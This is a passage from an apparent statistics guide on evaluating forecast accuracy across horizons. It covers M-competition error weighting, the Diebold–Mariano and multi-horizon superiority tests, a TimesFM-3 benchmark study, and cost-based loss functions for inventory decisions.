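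The M competitions set different horizons for different types of data. In M3, published in 2000, entrants forecast up to 6 years ahead for yearly series, 8 quarters ahead for quarterly series and 18 months ahead for monthly series. The organisers reported sMAPE at separate horizons and averaged it over horizons 1 to 4, 1 to 6 and so on, up to 1 to 18.

The overall average in the M3 competition gave every forecast equal weight. Monthly series made up 48% of the 3,003 series but 69% of the forecasts, because each had 18. Only monthly series had forecasts beyond horizon 8, so a change in the average error between horizons 8 and 9 could come from the change in series rather than the extra period.

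M4, held in 2018, averaged the errors over the horizons of each series first and then over the 100,000 series, so every series counted equally, however many horizons it had. The order matters when series have different numbers of horizons. If a yearly series has an average error of 10% over 6 forecasts and a monthly series has 20% over 18, M3's order gives 17.5% and M4's gives 15%.

Averaging by series first did not solve the mismatch in MASE. In M4's results the benchmark, a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment, had a MASE of 3.97 on yearly series, 1.37 on quarterly series and 1.06 on monthly series. Yearly series were 23% of the collection but accounted for 48% of the benchmark's overall MASE. Yearly forecasts reached six years ahead, but their errors were divided by the average one-year change, while the divisor for monthly series also used changes over a full year. If a yearly series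 rose by the same amount every year, the naive forecast would have a MASE of 3.5 over six years, the average of the numbers from 1 to 6. M4 then divided each method's overall MASE by the benchmark's, which made the final figure easier to read but did not reduce the heavy weight on yearly series.

M5 used the same 28-day horizon for all its series, so differences in horizon length could not affect the weights. Its scores still divided the errors of forecasts up to 28 days ahead by one-day changes.

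### When errors fall as the horizon lengthens

A forecaster who makes the best possible forecast of December's sales in October can do at least as well in November, because repeating October's forecast is always an option. An optimal forecaster's expected loss therefore cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, build tests on this property for squared error. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, extend it to quantile forecasts, and the median case covers MAE:

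E|Y − m(short)| ≤ E|Y − m(long)|

where m(short) and m(long) are the optimal median forecasts of the same outcome from a short and a long horizon.

If the error falls as the horizon lengthens, the short-horizon forecasts leave out useful information. Fosten and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a forecaster uses different models for short and long horizons, or leaves a relevant variable out of the short-horizon model. The naive forecasts of bicycle sales in the first section had absolute errors of 3, 8, 18 and 3 at horizons of one to four quarters. The error drops at the fourth quarter because the naive forecast then repeats a value from the same season. Year-old values were available for the other horizons too, and the seasonal naive forecast uses them.

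In Catt's study of the M4 monthly series, the median amount of information that one observation contains about a later one fell by 51% to 61% between horizons 1 and 18, depending on the type of series, but all six types had a local peak near 12 months. A method that relies only on the latest observation can therefore be more accurate a year ahead than nine months ahead, although an optimal forecaster who uses the whole history cannot.

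Measured error can fall at longer horizons for reasons other than poor forecasting. It can fall by chance in a short test, or because the horizons cover different dates and the longer forecasts happen to cover a calmer period. Comparing forecasts of the same target dates avoids the second problem, and Patton and Timmermann show that some of their results then hold even when the volatility of the series changes over time. They also warn that the result does not account for errors in estimating a model's parameters and need not hold in small samples when those errors matter.

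The guarantee also applies only to the loss that the forecaster minimises. Suppose a shop's net sales of a product are 0 in most months, but with probability 0.1 there is a bulk order of 10 in a "buying" month or a return of 10 in a "returns" month. The two kinds of month are equally likely, and the shop learns which kind is coming one month ahead but not two. One month ahead, the mean is 1 or −1, and forecasting it has an expected absolute error of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Two months ahead, the mean is 0 and the expected absolute error is only 1. The MSE, which the mean minimises, rises from 9 to 10. The MAE can therefore fall with the horizon even when the forecaster reports the correct mean at each one.

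Mean forecasts have another property that a company can check before any outcomes arrive. For an optimal mean forecast of a stationary series,

variance of the outcome = variance of the forecasts + MSE

The MSE of optimal forecasts cannot fall as the horizon grows, so the variance of those forecasts cannot rise. If forecasts for next year swing more than forecasts for next month, they are too volatile. This tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Patton and Timmermann point out that optimal forecasts of an invented series would pass without having any connection to the real one. When they tested the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts, conventional tests often found no departure from optimality, while some tests that combined several horizons did.

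### Uniform and average superiority

Testing each horizon separately often gives conflicting results. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2021) compares two ways of forecasting the earnings of production workers up to 24 months ahead. One method has the lower error at most horizons, but the difference is statistically significant at only six of the 23 horizons tested, and the second method has the lower error at six others. With so many tests, an inferior method is likely to come out ahead at some horizon by chance.

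He proposes two definitions of superiority over a whole set of horizons. Let d(h) be the expected loss of method 1 minus the expected loss of method 2 at horizon h, where the loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or some other penalty. Method 2 has uniform superior predictive ability if

min d(h) > 0

so that it is better at every horizon. It has average superior predictive ability if

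Σ w(h) × d(h) > 0

for chosen weights w(h) that add up to one, so that gains at some horizons can make up for losses at others. Uniform superiority implies average superiority, whatever the weights, provided that none is negative. In the weekly sales example, the naive forecast is uniformly superior to the mean over six weeks. Over 12 weeks it is superior only on average, with equal weights, and over 18 weeks the mean is superior on average.

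The average test requires a choice of weights. Quaedvlieg uses equal weights but mentions others, such as weights that decline with the horizon or that are smaller where the loss differences are more variable. He also warns that adding horizons can make it harder to detect a difference. In one simulation, the loss difference had the same mean at every horizon but its variance increased with the horizon, and the uniform test detected the better method less than half as often with 20 horizons as with one.

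Extra horizons add less evidence than extra dates, because errors at different horizons tend to move together. Four forecasts of the same half-year that all miss in the same direction are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) shows that the bank's errors generally shrank as the horizon shortened, but were positively correlated across horizons and kept the same sign for long periods. The bank's forecasts were too high in 2013–2016, when inflation was below target, and too low in 2021–2022, when inflation was above target.

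### The minimum statistic and its critical values

Quaedvlieg tests for uniform superiority by calculating the Diebold–Mariano statistic (the average loss difference divided by its standard error) at each horizon and taking the smallest. If that is high enough, method 2 is better at every horizon.

The test finds method 2 uniformly superior if the statistic exceeds a critical value, chosen so that this happens only 5% of the time when method 2 is not uniformly superior. For a single horizon the critical value is 1.645. For several horizons, Quaedvlieg adjusted the loss differences so that the two methods were equally accurate at every horizon, then estimated the critical value by repeatedly resampling blocks of the data. The smallest of many statistics tends to be low, so his critical value falls as horizons are added and can become negative. A method could then pass as uniformly superior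 despite doing worse in the sample at one of the horizons.

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) show in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* that this threshold is far too low. There can be no uniform winner even when the two methods differ at some horizons. For example, method 2 might be much better at eleven horizons and equal at the twelfth. Its statistics at the eleven horizons are then large, so the minimum is almost always the one at the twelfth, which behaves like an ordinary single-horizon statistic. The correct threshold for that case is 1.645, and a lower one produces too many false positives.

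The minimum of H statistics exceeds the threshold only if all of them do. If the statistics are independent and the methods are equal at every horizon, a 5% error rate therefore requires each statistic to exceed the threshold with probability 0.05^(1/H). That is also the false positive rate when the methods are equal at just one horizon and method 2 is far ahead at the rest.

| Number of horizons | Threshold if equal everywhere | False positives if equal at one horizon only |
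|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 55% |
| 12 | −0.77 | 78% |

Positive correlation between horizons reduces the problem but does not remove it. Monschang and colleagues simulated correlated loss differences with 1,000 observations and found that the original test's error rate rose drastically as they added horizons at which method 2 was more accurate. The error rate was correct only when the methods were equally accurate at all horizons.

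Their correction uses 1.645 regardless of the number of horizons. They prove that in large samples the false positive rate never exceeds 5%, and that it reaches 5% when the methods are equal at one horizon and method 2 is ahead at all the others. The corrected test needs no resampling. It is conservative when the methods are equal at several horizons, because a false positive then requires method 2 to pass the threshold by chance at all of them. If the methods are equal at two horizons and the results there are independent, the false positive rate is 0.05², or 0.25%.

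The correction changes the conclusions of Quaedvlieg's main application. He used squared error to compare direct forecasts with iterated ones, which apply a one-month model repeatedly, on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Monschang and colleagues re-examined the four series he had discussed individually.

| Series | Original conclusion | With the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
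| Inventory ratio for manufacturing and trade | Iterated forecasts uniformly better for every maximum horizon from 2 to 24 months | Significant only for a maximum horizon of 2 months |
| Interest rate | Iterated forecasts uniformly better for every maximum horizon | Significant only for a maximum horizon of 2 months |
| Employment | Iterated forecasts uniformly better at long maximum horizons | No support, because the statistic is negative |
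| Bond yield | Direct forecasts uniformly better for maximum horizons of 3 months or more | Not significant at any maximum horizon |

In the original results for all 170 series, iterated forecasts were uniformly better for about 20% of the series at a maximum horizon of 24 months. That share is probably too high because it was calculated with the same low thresholds. This problem does not affect the average test, which combines the horizons into a single loss difference and so has an ordinary threshold. By that test, iterated forecasts were better for 50% to 70% of the series. The single-horizon results were less stable. For one type of model, the test favoured iterated forecasts for almost 50% of the series at 19 months ahead but for only about 30% at 20 months.

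A test for the largest difference does not have this flaw. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that there is no horizon and stretch of months in which one inflation forecast outperforms another. A threshold based on two equally good forecasts is safe for this test, because that is the case in which the largest statistic is most likely to be high by chance. The smallest statistic is most likely to be high by chance when one method is ahead almost everywhere, and Quaedvlieg's threshold left out that case.

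Uniform superiority is a demanding standard, and with a correct threshold the test will often find no winner. Monschang and colleagues propose a weaker definition that still needs no weights. It sorts each method's expected losses at all horizons from smallest to largest and adds them up one at a time. Method 2 is superior if its running total is never higher than method 1's and is lower at least once. In the weekly sales example, the naive forecast meets this standard against the mean over 12 weeks, because its running total stays below the mean's, which is 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 120. Over 18 weeks neither method meets it, since the naive forecast has the smaller losses at first but the larger total. Monschang and colleagues leave a statistical test of this definition to future research.

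## Whether a difference in mean absolute error is more than noise

In any test, one method will almost always have the lower MAE, even if the two are equally good in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives an example with US inflation. If survey forecasts have an MSE of 1.80 in some sample and forecasts derived from bond prices have 1.92, the surveys were more accurate in that sample, but perhaps only by luck. The same is true of MAE, because the MAE from a test is an estimate of the expected absolute error, and other test periods would have given a different figure.

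### How much a measured MAE varies

If errors are independent and normal with a mean of zero, the standard deviation of the absolute error is about 76% of its mean. The standard error of an MAE based on n errors is therefore about 76%/√n of the MAE. Heavy tails and overlapping forecasts make the standard error larger.

| Number of errors | Independent, normal | Independent, heavy-tailed (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | Normal, six steps ahead, overlapping |
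|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 35% | 40% |
| 50 | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| 200 | 5% | 9% | 10% |

The last column is for naive forecasts of a random walk from successive origins. Two neighbouring forecasts share five of the six shocks that cause their errors, so they tend to miss by similar amounts. As a result, 200 of these errors estimate the mean absolute error about as precisely as 53 independent ones would.

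Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, show that a large set of forecasts can contain few independent errors. In their model of annual GDP growth, two forecast errors are independent if the periods between forecast date and target date do not overlap. Their German data contain 1,307 forecasts but only 32 target years, and forecasts of the same year tend to be wrong for the same reasons.

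Comparing two methods on the same periods removes some of the noise, because when a surprise raises both methods' errors, much of the increase cancels in the difference.

### The Diebold–Mariano test, step by step

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of whether a difference in mean absolute error is more than noise in 1995. Suppose a shop compares its old method with a new one over twelve weeks, forecasting two weeks ahead.

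| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, old | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Absolute error, new | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference, d(t) | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The new method has a 20% lower MAE. To test whether the expected difference is zero:

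1. Calculate d(t), the old method's absolute error minus the new method's, for each of the T periods, and take the mean, d̄ = 1.
2. Calculate the autocovariances of the differences, γ(j) = (1/T) × Σ (d(t) − d̄)(d(t−j) − d̄). Here γ(0) = 42/12 = 3.5 and γ(1) = 15/12 = 1.25.
3. Combine them into a variance that allows for autocorrelation, γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + … + γ(h−1)]. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of optimal forecasts h steps ahead are correlated over at most h − 1 periods. With h = 2 this gives 3.5 + 2.5 = 6.
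4. Divide the mean by its standard error: DM = 1/√(6/12) = 1.41.
5. Multiply by the small-sample correction, √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T] = 0.874, which gives 1.24.

When the methods are equally accurate, the uncorrected statistic is approximately normal in large samples and lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, who proposed the correction in 1997, compare the corrected statistic with a t-distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. The shop's statistic is below the threshold of 2.20 for 11 degrees of freedom, so the shop cannot rule out luck. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally accurate, is about 0.24. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 2.8 units.

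An ordinary paired t-test, which ignores the overlap between forecasts, would give a p-value of 0.10. If the differences kept the same mean and variance, the shop would need about 29 weeks for a significant result.

The correction matters most in short tests at long horizons. For forecasts six steps ahead, it reduces the statistic by 34% with 16 forecasts but by only 3% with 206. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning inflation forecasts with an economic benchmark, applies the correction to samples of 204 to 208.

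Diebold stresses that the test assumes little. The differences d(t) must have a constant mean and a finite variance, and the covariance between two of them must depend only on how far apart they are in time. The forecast errors may be biased, skewed or correlated between methods, and the forecasts can come from surveys or personal judgement. Running the test is equivalent to regressing d(t) on a constant with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. An analyst can add variables to that regression, for example to check whether one method does better in recessions.

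### When the test breaks down

The variance in step 3 can come out negative. If the shop's twelve differences had come from forecasts four weeks ahead, the formula would also include γ(2) = −1.58 and γ(3) = −2.08, and the variance would be −1.33, which has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found in simulations of forecasts six steps ahead that the variance was negative over 40% of the time with 8 observations, about 20% with 16, and rarely with 64.

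Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always finds a difference. Harvey and colleagues point out that this produces too many false positives in short tests. An alternative is to give longer lags less weight. Weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the three autocovariances change the shop's variance estimate from −1.33 to 2.75. For multi-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues prefer Coroneo and Iacone's method, which estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the differences, and its estimate cannot be negative. With m cycles, the method compares the statistic to a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

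Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that as the differences become more strongly autocorrelated, the test loses its ability to detect a better method, and beyond a certain point it often indicates differences in accuracy that do not exist. Naive benchmarks can cause this autocorrelation. For example, a constant 2% forecast of euro-area inflation has errors that keep the same sign for as long as inflation stays on one side of 2%. A simple model was more accurate than this forecast at short horizons, but the difference was not statistically significant. It can therefore be harder to show that a good method beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a nearly equal rival. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking how persistent the differences are before using the test.

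Rare, large errors can make the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favour the worse method. Suppose one method misses by 1 unit every week, while another is exactly right 99% of the time and misses by 200 otherwise. Their expected absolute errors are 1 and 2. In 82% of 20-week tests the second method never misses, so the estimated variance is zero and the statistic is infinite in favour of the worse method. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme quantiles. When a test sample contains very few of the outcomes that matter, the Diebold–Mariano test almost always finds a difference, whether or not one exists, and every valid test has almost no power, so changing the formula cannot make up for the missing data. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error and counts it separately.

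### Which accuracy measures suit the test

The test works with many penalties besides absolute error, but the differences need a finite mean and variance for their average to be approximately normal. Franses (2015) argues in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors meet this requirement, but that absolute percentage error, its symmetric version, and the error relative to a naive forecast's error in the same period do not. The last three all divide by something that can be close to zero.

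Franses checked this with a simulation in which

y(t) = 5 × x₁(t) + 5 × x₂(t) + noise

In a simulation, one forecaster knows only x₁ and the other only x₂. Both variables have the same variance, so the two forecasters are equally accurate. Each forecaster's model was fitted to 1,000 observations and used to make 1,000 one-step forecasts, with the model re-estimated each time. The experiment was repeated 10,000 times. In one version both variables had a mean of 0, and in the other their means were 10 and −10. With squared, absolute and scaled errors, the Diebold–Mariano statistic followed a normal distribution, as it should. With the other three error measures, its distribution was far from normal and differed between the two versions.

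The simulation is a harsh test of percentage errors because y averages zero in both versions, so it is weak evidence about sales that stay well above zero. His symmetric percentage error divides by |y + f|. The objection does not apply to the version that divides by |y| + |f|, which is bounded and so has a finite variance.

Franses concludes that his results support MASE as the standard measure, but on a single series they support MAE equally well. MASE divides every difference by the same constant, which scales the mean and its standard error equally and leaves the statistic unchanged. For the shop, it is 1.24 with either measure.

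### Many series and many tests

Testing on more series adds less precision than the count suggests if the series move together. Suppose a company compares two methods on 100 products over one month, and the differences in error have a correlation of 0.2 between products because the same holiday or price rise affects them all. The average difference is then only as precise as one from about five independent products, and testing 10,000 products would still be equivalent to testing about five. The company needs to test over more periods. It can then average the scaled differences over all products in each period and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to that single series of averages.

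When series are close to independent, each one can supply one observation. A forecaster can take the logarithm of the ratio of the two methods' MAEs on each series and test whether the average is zero, which is the natural test for an average relative MAE. Another option is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the methods by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total ranks of the positive and negative ones. Extreme series affect it less than they affect a t-test, but it does not test whether the mean difference is zero.

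For *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, recalculate the win rates and skill scores for each pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times to get intervals for both measures. On quantile forecasts, Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead of the others, while the intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlapped so much that either could be second. The intervals show how far the results depend on the choice of tasks, but not how they might change on the same tasks in another year.

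Running many tests also produces false positives. If you test 180 pairs of equally good methods at the 5% level, about nine will appear to differ. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and calls the first k significant. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant. Requiring every p-value to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, which limits the chance of even one false positive, would leave only the first.

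To compare many methods on a single series, researchers often use the model confidence set, which keeps every method that is not statistically distinguishable from the best. Someone who tries many models will probably find one that beats the benchmark by luck, and *Forecasting* describes tests by White and Hansen for this problem.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

A 2026 study by Ebrahim and colleagues used these methods to compare TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, with five classical forecasting methods. They simulated the data so that the model could not have seen the series in training and fixed the main design in a written protocol before making any forecasts.

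The series came from nine processes. Three were non-seasonal ARIMA models, which forecast from a series' past values and past errors. The others were a seasonal ARIMA model, exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality, a level with a sudden jump, growth that levels off, intermittent demand, and a series with changing volatility. Each process generated series with histories of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations, making 36 scenarios of 200 series each. Every method forecast the next 12 values of all 7,200 series.

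| Method | Scenarios with the lowest mean MASE | Median ratio to the best method | Worst ratio to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA, automatic ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| AutoETS, automatic exponential smoothing | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta, smoothing combined with a trend line | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |

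One simulation study compared TimesFM-3 with every classical method in each scenario, using a Wilcoxon test on the 200 paired differences in MASE. It did not use the Diebold–Mariano test because the simulated series were independent, so there was no autocorrelation to allow for. For each classical method, it applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 108 tests (36 scenarios at three ranges of horizons). Over all 12 steps, 132 of the 180 comparisons were significant, and 113 of those favoured TimesFM-3. Against AutoARIMA, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9, with no significant difference in the other 16.

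They also calculated confidence intervals for the median ratio of the two methods' errors, first for each scenario separately and then wide enough to hold for all 36 scenarios at once. The joint intervals were about 1.9 times as wide.

| Opponent | TimesFM-3 better / worse, separate intervals | TimesFM-3 better / worse, joint intervals |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 11 / 9 | 8 / 4 |
| Seasonal naive | 22 / 8 | 17 / 7 |
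| Theta | 28 / 1 | 23 / 0 |
| AutoETS | 25 / 3 | 17 / 0 |
| Average of three | 27 / 3 | 15 / 2 |

Series length explains much of the difference in accuracy between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA. On the seasonal ARIMA data, TimesFM-3 had a 42% lower MASE when there were only 24 observations, because two seasonal cycles were too few for AutoARIMA to fit a seasonal model. With four or more cycles, AutoARIMA was 21–24% more accurate. These results are the opposite of the protocol's prediction that classical methods would have their largest advantage on the shortest series.

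The study also measured the noise in MASE. With 24 monthly observations, the denominator is an average of only 12 seasonal differences. On the seasonal ARIMA process, the denominator's standard deviation across series was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for 200 observations. On the exponential smoothing process it was between 34% and 44% at every length, so a longer history did not help. The level of MASE in these scenarios is therefore imprecise. Ratios of two methods' errors on the same series were much less affected, because the denominator cancels. When two MASEs are subtracted, a small denominator exaggerates the difference but cannot change which method has the lower error.

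The standard error of the paired difference from AutoARIMA was typically 2.1% of AutoARIMA's MASE, and Ebrahim and colleagues estimate that the tests would probably miss differences below about 6%. The 16 comparisons without a significant difference therefore do not show that the two methods are equally accurate.

The choice of test mattered most for intermittent demand. A t-test showed TimesFM-3 to be better than the seasonal naive forecast at every length (p < 0.0001), while the Wilcoxon test detected no difference. TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on 65–72% of the series, but the seasonal naive forecast failed badly on some of the rest.

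Later checks with random parameters, heavier tails and outliers gave similar patterns. But the small worst ratio of 1.31 depends partly on how the methods were compared. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the classical methods the true seasonal period, which made the seasonal naive forecast very hard to beat on short seasonal series. When the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for AutoARIMA. In a longer test, AutoARIMA had the smaller worst ratio at steps 25 to 48.

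On 1,000 real monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914, AutoARIMA 0.923 and the average of three methods 0.907. The differences were not significant. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3's mean MASE was 12% higher than AutoARIMA's, 0.607 against 0.540, but the difference was not significant. All 101 forecasts cover the same 18 months of one economy, so the series are far from independent.

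### What a significant difference does not establish

A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With 20,000 independent series instead of 200, the standard error in the TimesFM-3 study would be a tenth as large, and differences of about 0.6% would become detectable, but an improvement that small might not justify the cost of changing software.

A model can have a statistically significantly lower MAE than another and still not produce useful forecasts. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a 22–26% lower MASE than the best classical method, with adjusted p-values below 0.0001. But its RMSSE was higher at every length, and always forecasting zero gave a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 did.

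Diebold emphasises that the test compares forecasts, not models. A significant result shows that luck cannot easily explain why one set of forecasts was better, but it does not show that the model behind them is closer to the truth. To judge which model is closer, he recommends methods that use all the data, because holding some back wastes information.

The methods' relative accuracy may also change over time. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that if one method is better in the first half of the test period and the other in the second, the average difference can be zero and a significance test may detect nothing. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test compares the methods over shorter windows to find such changes. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that a changing mean difference also inflates the estimated variance, which makes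 real differences harder to detect.

The "actual" values may also be estimates. Statistical agencies revise GDP figures for years, and Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that rankings by absolute error can then be wrong even if the published figures are right on average. Suppose true growth is 10, and the first published figure is 9 with probability 2/3 and 12 with probability 1/3, so its mean is 10. Measured against that figure, a forecast of 10 has an expected absolute error of 1.33 and a forecast of 9 has an expected absolute error of 1, so the less accurate forecast ranks higher.

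Squared error ranks the two forecasts correctly, 2 against 3, and the gap of 1 is the same as it would be with the true value. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that only Bregman functions keep the gap the same for every unbiased measurement. They advise extreme caution with published comparisons that use absolute error to rank inflation and GDP forecasts. With squared error, more accurate measurements of US GDP growth gave stronger evidence that forecasts made closer to the target date were better.

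## What a single average of absolute errors leaves out

A statistically significant difference in MAE can matter little to the person using the forecasts. Averaging absolute errors discards the direction of each error, its consequences, the forecaster's uncertainty and the order in which the errors occurred, and many decisions depend on one of these.

### Misses in one direction

Suppose a furniture maker compares two forecasts of weekly chair sales over four weeks.

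| Week | Sales | Balanced forecast | Error | Low forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 47 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 59 | −3 | 53 | 3 |
| 3 | 52 | 49 | 3 | 49 | 3 |
| 4 | 58 | 61 | −3 | 55 | 3 |

Both forecasts have an MAE of 3 and an RMSE of 3, but the mean error is 0 for the balanced forecast and 3 for the low one. If the workshop builds what the forecast suggests and customers wait for their chairs, the balanced forecast never leaves it more than 3 chairs behind because its errors cancel out, while the low forecast leaves it 12 behind after four weeks. *Error measures* gives this cancelling-out as the usual reason to prefer unbiased forecasts. The low forecast is easier to correct, though, because adding 3 to it each week removes the error completely, whereas no constant adjustment lowers the MAE of the balanced forecast.

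Together, the MAE and the mean error show how much of the error lies on each side. If U is the average shortfall (counting weeks without one as zero) and O is the average surplus, then

MAE = U + O

mean error = U − O

so U is half the sum of the two measures and O is half their difference. For the low forecast, U is 3 and O is 0. For the balanced one, both are 1.5.

### When running out costs more than overstocking

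MAE counts a unit of shortfall and a unit of surplus equally. Suppose a bakery loses $4 for every loaf it is short and $1 for every loaf it throws away, and that tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 loaves. Baking one more loaf wastes $1 if demand turns out lower and saves $4 if it turns out higher. The extra loaf is worth baking as long as

4 × P(demand is higher) > 1 × P(demand is lower)

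The two sides are equal when the probability that demand is lower is 4/5, so the best order is the 80% quantile, 180 loaves. In general, the best quantile is the cost of a unit short divided by that cost plus the cost of a unit left over.

| Loaves baked | Average surplus | Average shortfall | Expected absolute error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (median) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | $62.50 |
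| 170 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 29 | $42.50 |
| 180 (80% quantile) | 32 | 2 | 34 | $40.00 |
| 190 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 | $42.50 |

Moving from the median to the 80% quantile raises the expected absolute error by 36% and lowers the cost by 36%.

The pinball loss, half the quantile score used earlier for lubricant sales, turns this into an error measure. For a forecast of the p-quantile, it weights each unit of shortfall by p and each unit of surplus by 1 − p. At p = 0.8, the bakery's cost is five times the pinball loss. At p = 0.5, both weights are one half, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error, or 12.5 for the median order of 150 loaves.

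Substituting U and O gives a useful shortcut:

average pinball loss = ½ × MAE + (p − ½) × mean error

The MAE and the mean error of a set of forecasts are therefore enough to work out what ordering the forecast amounts would have cost at any ratio of unit costs. For the order of 180 loaves, the mean error is −30, and the loss is 17 − 9 = 8, a fifth of $40.

Over-forecasting sometimes costs more than under-forecasting. A wind farm that sells its power a day ahead must buy any shortfall. In *Improving Sequential Market Coordination via Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2024), the most profitable forecast for the wind farms is the 1/16 quantile, which implies that a missing unit costs fifteen times as much as an excess one. But a model trained on the operating cost of the whole power system achieved a lower system cost than that quantile did. *Deriving Loss Function for Value-oriented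 Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) compares a model trained for accuracy with one trained on operating cost. The cost-trained model had the higher RMSE because it predicted less wind power, but it lowered the operating cost from $1,591 to $1,569 in one test and from $1,558 to $1,513 in another.

### Does a lower MAE lower the cost of stock?

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated stock ordering with one-day-ahead forecasts from seven models, using 28 days of Walmart food sales in California from the M5 data. Each order equalled the forecast. Each surplus unit cost 1, and each unit short cost 2, 5 or 10. The average shortfall and surplus below follow from their published costs.

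| Model | MAE | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Cost, shortage at 2 | Cost, shortage at 5 | Cost, shortage at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.505 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | 1.293 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 1.243 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN (neural network) | 1.293 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |

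Models with lower MAEs generally cost less, and all three beat the naive forecast on both MAE and cost. But gradient boosting and the temporal CNN have the same MAE, and the CNN costs 5% less when a shortage costs 5 times as much as a surplus, because it forecasts slightly too high. The LSTM has the lowest MAE and costs the least when a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, but the CNN costs less than the LSTM once that ratio exceeds about 3.5. The simulation probably understates the possible savings, since it orders the same point forecast at every cost ratio. At a ratio of 5 to 1, the best order is the 83% quantile of demand.

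Real inventory rules are more complicated, and under them the link between forecast error and cost can disappear. In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated truck breakdowns at four dealers in 48 scenarios with different numbers of trucks, part lifetimes and fleet growth. They fitted seven methods to two years of spare-parts demand and forecast the third year. A second simulator then used the forecasts to set safety stocks and reorder points, and added up the costs of storage, ordering, transport, rush orders and poor service.

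| Method | MAE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820,000 |
| SVR | 0.50 | 840,000 |
| SBA, a variant of Croston's method | 0.51 | 780,000 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 740,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| TSB, another variant | 0.57 | 780,000 |

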